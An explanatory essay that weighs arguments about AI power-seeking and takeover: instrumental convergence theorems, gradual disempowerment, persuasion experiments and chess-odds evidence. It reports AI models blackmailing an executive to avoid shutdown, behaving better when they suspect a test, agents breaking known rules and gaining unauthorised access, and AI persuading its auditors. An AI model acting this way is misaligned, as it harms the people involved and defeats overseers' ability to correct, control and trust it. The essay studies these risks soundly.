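*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the list, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. On this view, an AI that gives up the goal of making paperclips isn't choosing bad means to that goal, because it no longer has it. That may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't undermine Dung's point that an AI judging the change by its present goal would usually avoid it.

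*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the assumption behind the whole list, that one overriding goal determines everything else an agent does. Evolved agents such as humans don't work like that, and the paper predicts that any truly intelligent AI will be similarly flexible. A person who wants sleep, company and good food won't sacrifice all of them for money. Having many goals restrains the pursuit of any one of them, but it doesn't make power less useful. People find money useful largely because they want many different things.

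### A choice between one ending and three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument mathematically. It examines whether the expectation that AI would seek power is just a projection of human instincts, as Pinker and LeCun suspect.

Their AI lives in a world with a finite number of states, like positions in a video game. A *reward function* gives every state a number, which is what the AI earns for being there. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and an *optimal* policy earns the most reward possible over time. The power of a state is then how well an optimal AI could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

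POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the AI can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the AI can't influence where it already is. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

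As a small example, suppose an AI stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, in which somebody has switched the AI off. The right path leads to a room with three doors, each leading to a different end state. The AI will stay forever in whichever end state it reaches, so we can ignore anything it earns on the way.

Suppose we know nothing about the AI's goal, so we give each of the four end states a random value, independently and from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the best. One end state is on the left and three are on the right, so the AI turns right with a probability of 75%. It does so because it has more chances of finding something it likes there, not because it fears being off.

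If each value is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the power of the off state is 0.5, the average of one draw. The power of the room with three doors is 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

The 75% doesn't depend on the values being independent. Any four different numbers, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 9 is on the left in six of them and on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues' proofs use the same method of swapping which states get which rewards. If the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller set, then for every reward function that favours the smaller set there is a swapped version that favours the larger. So among all the swapped versions, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

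That guarantees only that at least half of them favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the figure to at least three quarters for a small world like this one, with four endings. The minimum share rises with the number of doors on the right, and is k/(k + 1) for k doors. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies reaches one ending, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands, so fewer than one reward function in a thousand would favour dying at once.

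Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, and that AI trained for complicated tasks is rarely optimal. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so the reward isn't random. They did not show that an AI that seeks power in their sense would take power from others, though they conjecture that it would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

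### Trained goals are not random draws

The 75% in the worked case comes entirely from not knowing the AI's goal. Suppose engineers train the AI to value being off, when they ask for it, above anything behind the three doors. Suppose the training works nine times in ten and otherwise produces random values. The AI then has a 92.5% chance of turning left, which is 90% plus a quarter of the remaining 10%. A million extra doors on the right would lower that only to about 90%, so the quality of the training matters far more than the number of doors.

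Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same objection using the example of an old lady trying to cross the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and if you swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. If you add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the numbers among the options would make him a criminal. But adding those options doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his values didn't come from shuffling.

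He also shows that the result depends on how one describes being off, just as the answer in van Fraassen's cube factory depends on how one describes the cubes. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the AI can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 end states and the room on the right still has three, an AI with random values would prefer an end state in Dreamland 1,000 times in 1,003. The reasoning that made the AI avoid being switched off now implies that it would almost always choose Dreamland. That seems absurd, since any sensible AI would regard a thousand dreams as much the same thing. But then the AI's choice depends on how it sees the states, not on how many there are.

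The theorems still refute the claim that only something like an evolved instinct could make a machine avoid being switched off, since the AI at the fork has no instincts. But as a forecast of what real AI will do, they are only as reliable as the assumption that its goals are set at random.

Training can go wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Its designers had chosen a bad reward, but an agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a good one, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. One agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

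Thorstad thinks we can learn little from failures like these about systems trained on nearly all of human writing. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available. It refused, and explained that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is good evidence that the model recognised the plan as wrong, but weaker evidence of what a model would do if something stood in the way of a task it had to finish.

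### How close is close enough

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, makes a different objection to the idea that any flaw in an AI's goals would be fatal. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) points out that people already live with others whose values differ from theirs. If an AI's values differed from yours no more than your neighbour's do, a future it shaped might be no worse for you than one your neighbour shaped. So to predict disaster, one has to show both that nobody can align AI perfectly and that the error would be large enough to be disastrous, and nobody knows how large that is.

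Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If one component were left out, such as our dislike of boredom, the ideal future might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a programmer listing human values from memory might forget boredom. She suspects the worry dates from a time when the plan for AI seemed closer to writing such a list.

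This is a strong reply to the older arguments, but the comparison is limited because we can't inspect a goal directly, the way we can check a picture for noses. We can only observe behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Grace herself allows that training might accidentally create a system that understands what its trainers want and pretends to want it too, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

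Grace also doubts that useful AI has to pursue its goals relentlessly. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees by switching the heating on and off, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. One that pursued 68 degrees by every possible means would influence your culture and build a mining empire, which is far more than most customers would want. Grace imagines an AI that works to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, as a capable executive would, and never thinks of inventing a technology to manipulate shoppers' brains.

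Customers have good reason to avoid an agent that causes trouble for them but, as Grace admits, less reason to avoid one that causes trouble for somebody else. The market may therefore favour more relentless agents than is good for everyone. For example, a company might accept a ruthless negotiating agent if it was ruthless only to other companies.

### From keeping options open to taking control

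Even if an AI got its goals at random, it might not try to take over. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly selected desires and asks which choices she would be biased towards. He finds that she would be biased towards actions with more predictable results, keeping her present desires, and choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards surviving, making herself cleverer or acquiring resources.

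Sia's bias towards choices that could lead to more choices doesn't mean she wants to survive, and it can make her favour dangerous options. Gallow illustrates this with a game in which she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, but many begin with roulette, such as playing once and stopping, or playing twice and stopping. If her desires about all these plans are random, her favourite probably begins with pulling the trigger.

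He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be slightly more inclined to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

Gallow's examples contain little that resembles earning money or gaining computing power, which would help Sia with almost anything she might want. His failure to find a bias towards resources is therefore weaker evidence than the biases he did find. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers cases closer to these. He says an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. An agent with almost any goal will prefer one position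 to another if it keeps all the options it would have in the other and can also shift the odds somewhat in any direction it likes. Extra money or energy comes close to putting an agent in such a position.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, in a world with four possible outcomes, an agent in position A can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, and each of the others then has a chance of one in six. The table gives each agent's best chance of getting an outcome it likes.

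| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that likes three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| An agent that likes only one | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easily pleased wants the power to prevent the one outcome it considers a disaster, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote its favourite outcome. You can't say which kind of power an agent would seek unless you know something about its goals.

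Near-absolute power is an important exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome it chose would be at least as well off as in any other position, whatever it wanted. Almost any agent would therefore have reason to seek such power, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt required great sacrifices. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little about AIs with many strong rivals, but much more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. So a wide capability gap might give an AI a reason to seek control that it wouldn't have among equals.

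One person's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza together who all want mushrooms and green peppers, though each would give way if anyone asked for something different. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Conflict arises when people want different toppings and won't give way.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power is useful for most goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He uses money as an example. It would help him with many of his goals and he wants to be paid, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The formal results give good support to the first claim and some support to the second. To predict a catastrophe, one would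 also need to know how much the AI cared about the harm its pursuit of power did to people.

The critics have found a gap in the argument, but they haven't shown that AI would leave people in charge. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow thinks the way to learn more is careful empirical work on what goals AI systems are likely to have.

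### What models do under pressure

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025), tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, the model handles email at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness but no instruction to protect itself. The emails it reads show that an executive is having an affair, and that he plans to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with a system that has a different goal.

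| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to blackmail the executive |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it. They would presumably have passed Thorstad's test about the tumours. When Lynch and colleagues removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals, the models stopped blackmailing. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

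The figures don't estimate how often an AI assistant would blackmail someone at a real company. Lynch and colleagues wrote the story so that the model had few other ways to protect its goal, and they put the executive's secret almost next to the threat to the model. They knew of no similar case in actual use. The models had also been trained on many stories about computers that resist being switched off, so they may have been imitating those stories. That would help explain the blackmail, but it wouldn't make it less harmful to the executive.

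Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. The model may have behaved better because it suspected it was being watched, or the runs where it suspected a test may have differed in some other way. Either way, a good result on a test the model can recognise is weak evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

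Reports in 2026 also described AI agents that broke rules they knew about.

### Steady pursuit or a mess

The arguments from Omohundro and Bostrom assume an agent that pursues its goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues tested whether the failures of more capable models look like that. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part of the error that is the same every time, and *variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

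incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two faulty heating controllers are meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. The first always sets it to 24, so its bias is 4, its variance is 0, and its incoherence is 0. The second picks 16 or 24 at random, so its bias is 0, its variance is 16, and its incoherence is 1. Both are always wrong by four degrees, but only the first acts as if it had the goal of a warmer room.

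Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, among other things. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were generally more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, and think the steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

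That is evidence against the idea that models automatically become single-minded as they become more capable. But incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. Suppose a better model cuts bias² from 16 to 1 and variance from 16 to 4. Incoherence then rises from 50% to 80%, even though both kinds of error shrink. Errors on chemistry questions also aren't a measure of a system's goals, since it could answer those questions erratically while consistently trying to stay switched on. And incoherence could itself be dangerous in a system that runs a power grid.

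### Whether training can fix it

If goals come from training, better training should produce better goals, and some experiments suggest that it can. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. When they trained a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma yourself. Training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories in which AIs behave well, also helped.

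Training a model directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. Its test score improved, but separate audits found no similar improvement in its behaviour. The experiment supports Thorstad's point that training doesn't draw goals at random, but it also shows that a model can pass a test without learning the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

AI can do some of the work of making models behave as people intend. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People already knew how to measure these failures, so an agent could try a fix, check the score and try again. This doesn't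 work if nobody has thought of the failure, or if the model hides it during tests.

Anthropic's researchers don't think they have solved the problem. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, since some training does carry over to very different situations, but developers can't yet count on it.

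### From present models to far abler ones

One clear case in an experiment on present models is enough to prove that a system can harm people in pursuit of a goal without anyone asking it to and without evolved instincts. Experiments can also compare training methods and show whether a problem grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

Tests can't establish how often a far more capable system would misbehave. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are a fair sample of the situations it will meet, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million tasks. And the tests can't be a fair sample for a superhuman AI if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, none of them puts a model in a position where it could actually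 take control. If Tarsney is right, an unknown goal is most likely to make an AI seek power when it is in that position.

A more capable model may be better at recognising tests. If it had bad values and understood that failing would lead to retraining, it would have a reason to pass them, just as a model with good values would pass them. So a perfect score could become less informative as models improve, unless researchers can also check the model's goals by looking inside it.

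The same caution applies to bad results such as Claude Opus 4's 96%, especially since Kutasov and colleagues have found training that nearly eliminates some kinds of misbehaviour. Results from several generations of models would be more useful than any single result. If the same kind of training kept working as models became much more capable, that would be a reason to expect it to work on the next model.

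## Whether greater intelligence gives the power to harm

Even if a future AI has a goal that conflicts with ours and no training has removed it, the AI can't hurt anyone unless it has the power to. People who fear superhuman AI usually assume that enough intelligence would bring that power, but many sceptics doubt it.

### Thinking well and getting your way

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding points out that whether the cleverer party decides what happens depends on what "clever" means. If intelligence is the general ability to achieve goals, the claim is true by definition, because whoever has more of it will get what they want more often. If intelligence is the ability to think well, roughly what an IQ test measures, the claim is a prediction that could be false. Vinding complains that writers switch between the two meanings,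 arguing that a machine will think better than people and then treating this as proof that it will get its way.

In his example, everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars go no faster and their power stations produce no more energy. They could design better machines, but many existing ones already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, and an engine at 40% could double its efficiency only once.

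Vinding is right about the ambiguity, but his example is about economic growth, and causing harm doesn't require efficient engines. People with an IQ of 200 might be unable to improve a turbine much but still able to design a terrible virus.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between capability and power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but reply that people can intervene both before capability turns into power and before power turns into a loss of human control. For instance, a bank could let an AI look for fraud but not move money. This works as long as AI has only the power that people give it, but the agents that hacked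 Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 got access that nobody had given them.

### Extinct birds and conquered empires

The gorilla problem compares only one pair of species, but there are others. People settled New Zealand around the year 1300 and found nine species of moa, flightless birds, the largest of which weighed over 200 kilograms. Within about two centuries all nine were extinct. The settlers hunted the adults, ate the eggs and burned the forest, though there were probably only a few thousand settlers when most of the birds died. Many large animals also disappeared from Australia and the Americas after people arrived, though researchers still debate how much a changing climate contributed.

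People drove the moa to extinction without setting out to, much as Hawking's dam builders kill ants. But many species have done well despite being far less intelligent than their neighbours. As Grace remarks, elephants have not "won over gnats". Gnats breed quickly and need little that an elephant wants. People are more like moa, since they breed slowly and take up a lot of land. Unlike moa or gnats, though, people can understand what is happening to them and organise against it.

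Small human groups have also conquered much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and his side captured the Aztec capital two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. These cases are evidence that a small force can defeat an empire, but the Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the cases don't show that greater intelligence gives a group that power.

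The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but these weren't enough by themselves. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed many Aztecs, including their new emperor, and tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies fought alongside Cortés in the final siege. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war had split the Inca empire.

Disease and local allies helped the Spanish conquer much of the Americas, and a superhuman AI might find equivalents, perhaps by designing a disease or offering to help one country against another. But these advantages didn't always bring the Spanish victory. The Mapuche of southern Chile had time to copy what made their enemy strong. They learned to fight on horseback, killed the Spanish governor in 1598, and stayed largely independent until the 1880s. People can't copy a faster mind, but they can use AI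 of their own. Grace argues that the right comparison is between an AI agent and people equipped with the best AI tools of the day. That gap may be much smaller than the one between an AI and people without such tools.

### Clever parties that fail

In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the published version of a talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues against the case for fearing AI. He accepts that minds much cleverer than ours may be possible, but denies that cleverness is enough to get what you want. His best-known example, repeated in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), is that Stephen Hawking couldn't persuade a cat to get into a carrier.

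Cegłowski uses Hawking, whose illness left him almost unable to move, because an AI on a server has no hands and would also have to get what it wanted by talking. But Hawking could have asked an assistant to pick up the cat. An AI would likewise only have to persuade people, some of whom would be willing to work for pay.

Cegłowski's other example is the Australian army's campaign against emus. In 1932 soldiers with machine guns went to Western Australia to protect wheat from about 20,000 of the birds. The emus scattered whenever the shooting started, and the soldiers left after killing fewer than a thousand. The cleverer side then changed its method. The government paid bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. The emus survived as a species largely because Australians only wanted to save their crops.

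Grace doesn't find that intelligence outweighs everything else among people. By the rough estimates she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't especially influential. Intelligence is a useful advantage, but money, allies and a good reputation help too.

She thinks people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate what they discover. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. So she doesn't expect a single AI somewhat cleverer than any person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

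This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman machine, but it is much weaker against many machines. A company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computers, which nobody could do with von Neumann. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's shared knowledge and at coordinating. She adds that much of a person's power depends on being employed, paid and listened to, and people could refuse AI those things.

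### Chess without a queen

Chess can be used to measure how much extra material makes up for a gap in ability. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program with versions trained to start the game with pieces missing. Players usually count a knight or bishop as worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. A full army is worth 39, so a program that starts without its queen gives up nearly a quarter of its material.

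The handicap that a grandmaster needs against a chess program has risen quickly. In three official matches against grandmasters, an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, played without one of its knights and in total won three games, drew eight and lost ten, according to Marcogio9 (2024), a contributor to the project. By December 2025, Leela was beating grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games while playing without a rook, and its handicap versions had played over a million games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In one experiment, Leela gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight (Leela Chess Zero, 2026).

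| What the program gives up | Kind of game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Official matches against grandmasters | Komodo Dragon scored 7 points out of 21 |
| A rook | Rapid, against grandmasters | Leela wins clearly |
| A queen, for a knight | Blitz, mostly against international masters | Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games |
| A queen | Blitz | A human close to international master strength breaks even |

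In blitz chess, each player has only a few minutes. At queen odds, where the chess engine Leela starts without its queen, only very strong players, such as international masters (the title below grandmaster), can expect to hold their own in blitz. Nearly everyone else loses. People do better in slower games, and better still when Leela starts with more pieces missing. One amateur who had given up at queen odds finally won, after about nine games, when Leela started without both its bishops and both its knights. Leela had so few possible moves that he could check that he was safe against each one.

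Leela wins these games by exploiting how humans play, according to Lichess, the site where people play it. It doesn't look for the objectively best moves, which would only delay defeat against a perfect opponent. For example, it avoids exchanging pieces, even when that worsens its position, because exchanges would make the game simpler for the human. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, written by a player, says that facing it "feels like playing chess while tired".

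A large gap in ability can outweigh a large material disadvantage, but not an unlimited one. A beginner can beat any chess program that has only its king left. An AI in the real world would also start with a handicap, since it would own nothing and have no legal rights, and people could switch it off.

Chess may still be misleading because it is a closed game. Like Go, it allows far more practice than a war or an economy would, and the human can't call for help, refuse to play or unplug the opponent. But a closed game also protects the human in some ways. Leela can't invent a new piece or be given back its missing queen during a game. Outside chess, an AI could invent a technology that nobody had thought to guard against, and companies keep giving AI systems money to spend and computers to control.

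The room for improvement also varies from task to task. Nobody, however clever, can beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses. Grace thinks AI probably won't be able to forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because small errors grow too fast. If wars and elections are unpredictable in the same way, a superhuman planner would gain less from planning than a chess program does.

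### Talking people round

If Cegłowski is right that an AI would have to get its way by talking, it matters how persuasive AI is. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned AI or human who tried to change their mind. They weren't told which it was. Afterwards they rated the policy again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, instructed to rely on information.

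Hackenburg and colleagues tried to get the best from the human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. They also ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive, and hired professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

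| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but that could have been chance. None of the 275 ordinary people and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

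The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its checkable factual claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found facts mattered more than tailoring the message to the listener, though results on tailoring are mixed.

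The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. When people got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

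Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The study doesn't quite test this, because giving 21p to a charity is hardly against a person's interests. Participants also didn't know their persuaders and had agreed to take part for pay. A voter can ignore a chatbot, and someone who hears from a trusted friend may be harder to persuade.

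Still, these were ordinary commercial models, and the human experts' only remaining advantage was patience. A 13-point shift that fades in months gives only limited influence, and swaying a whole country that way would take repeated conversations with millions of people. But an AI that only had to persuade one engineer to grant it access wouldn't need the effect to last. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could persuade the people who audit it, though their experiments don't show how well a trained auditor would resist.

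### When AI's power costs people theirs

Even a powerful AI might leave people with all the power they have now. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks what would have to be true for humanity to lose power when AI gains it.

Bales starts by distinguishing power *to* do something, which is the ability to achieve things, from power *over* someone, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. One person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it, as in Tarsney's pizza example, whereas illegitimate power over people always has a victim. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to seek power to do things, so it doesn't immediately follow that anyone else would lose power.

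Bales argues that an AI might seek power over people because it wanted their labour or feared that they would switch it off. This requires what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", in which the AI is strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to need or fear them. An AI that skipped this zone, going straight from too weak to far too strong, would have little reason to rule anyone. Even in that zone, the AI would have to find force more effective than trade, which is doubtful when a failed attack could provoke retaliation by people and the AI systems on their side.

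The other way an AI could harm people is by taking resources, which requires no Goldilocks zone. An AI that took most of the land and energy could ruin people's lives without giving them orders, as the settlers ruined the lives of the moa. How much it would take depends on its goals. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit or deadline, could always use more.

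Bales also distinguishes between kinds of loss that the word "disempowerment" can cover. If AI settled the rest of the galaxy and left people in charge of Earth, humanity would have almost no say in the future of civilisation, but daily life could go on much as before. Bales calls this disenfranchisement. If people could no longer get food or build a decent life, they would suffer what he calls incapacitation, which is clearly worse.

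His paper ends with ten claims that the case for radical disempowerment relies on.

| Subject | Claims |
|---|---|
| AI's goals | Some systems pursue goals; some of those goals are very broad; people can't control them well enough; the goals give a reason to seek power |
| AI's chances of success | Some of these systems are much more capable than people at relevant tasks; they outnumber people; people voluntarily hand them a lot of power |
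| The situation | The Goldilocks zone exists; force works better than cooperation; AI gains power in ways that cost people theirs |

The ten claims don't all have to be true for people to lose power, and people might keep it even if all ten were true. Bales thinks the case is fairly strong if AI is as capable and insatiable as Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume, but finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative. The claim that people will hand over power voluntarily seems the most likely of the ten to be true, and another account of how humanity could lose control depends mainly on it.

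### Losing influence without an attack

Aguirre's chief executive, who ends up clicking "yes, go ahead" all day, loses her power without anyone taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyone could lose power this way, even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize control.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people can vote, go on strike or shop elsewhere. Another is that these systems can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Companies need workers, so they pay them wages and then compete to sell them things. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states and culture.

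| | Why it depends on people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | Workers do the work and spend most of the money | AI does the work, so money stops flowing mainly to workers |
| The state | It needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders | AI companies pay the taxes, and machines do the policing and paperwork |
| Culture | Ideas need living people to pass them on | AI creates and spreads ideas, including ones that ruin the people who adopt them |

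Competition drives the change, as it does for Aguirre's chief executive, and each choice can be sensible for whoever makes it. People might not feel harm at first, because the economy would be growing. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model in which wages rise for a while, then collapse before machines can do every job. Rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that people's position was secure.

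Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil needs less from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the people whose support it needs, but it still needs people to staff its police and army. A state that automated both would not, and protesters there couldn't hope for officers to refuse to shoot.

Kulveit and colleagues think using one system to repair another may only move the problem. If AI replaced most workers, for example, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. The companies could also spend their growing profits lobbying against such taxes, as tobacco companies lobbied against rules on smoking.

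In the milder outcome, people stay rich while AI makes more and more of the decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

Their argument also helps answer an objection from Grace, who observes that much of the case for fearing AI would apply to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, but haven't destroyed the world. One difference is that corporations consist of people, who need food and clean air themselves and sometimes refuse to do terrible things. A corporation made up of AI would lack that restraint.

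### Replies to gradual disempowerment

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that any individual today would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but this hardly ever happens because other people don't collude. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against humanity either, and predicts "checks and balances forever".

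Cowen's point is a strong argument against expecting a planned takeover by many AIs at once, but a weaker one against expecting gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a plan. Factory owners competed with each other, and handloom weavers' wages fell without any conspiracy against them. The lone individual in Cowen's example is safe partly because the laws that protect her were made for people like her, by people who also need them.

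A stronger reply is that wages are not the only income. If AI systems can't own property, everything they earn goes to their owners, who are people. Humanity would then be richer than ever, even if nobody had a job, and a government could tax the profits and share them out. On this account, the likelier danger is that a small group of owners and officials would hold nearly all the power. That would be very bad for most people, but AI would not have taken humanity's place. Those few would also have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and perhaps AI advisers who could warn them.

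This depends on the advisers being honest and on the owners being able to exercise control over what they own. Shareholders who couldn't follow what their companies were doing would own them as a small child owns a trust fund. That might be fine if alignment worked well, as it is for a child with a good trustee. Gradual disempowerment is most plausible when AI is good enough that people rely on it, but not quite good enough to justify that reliance.

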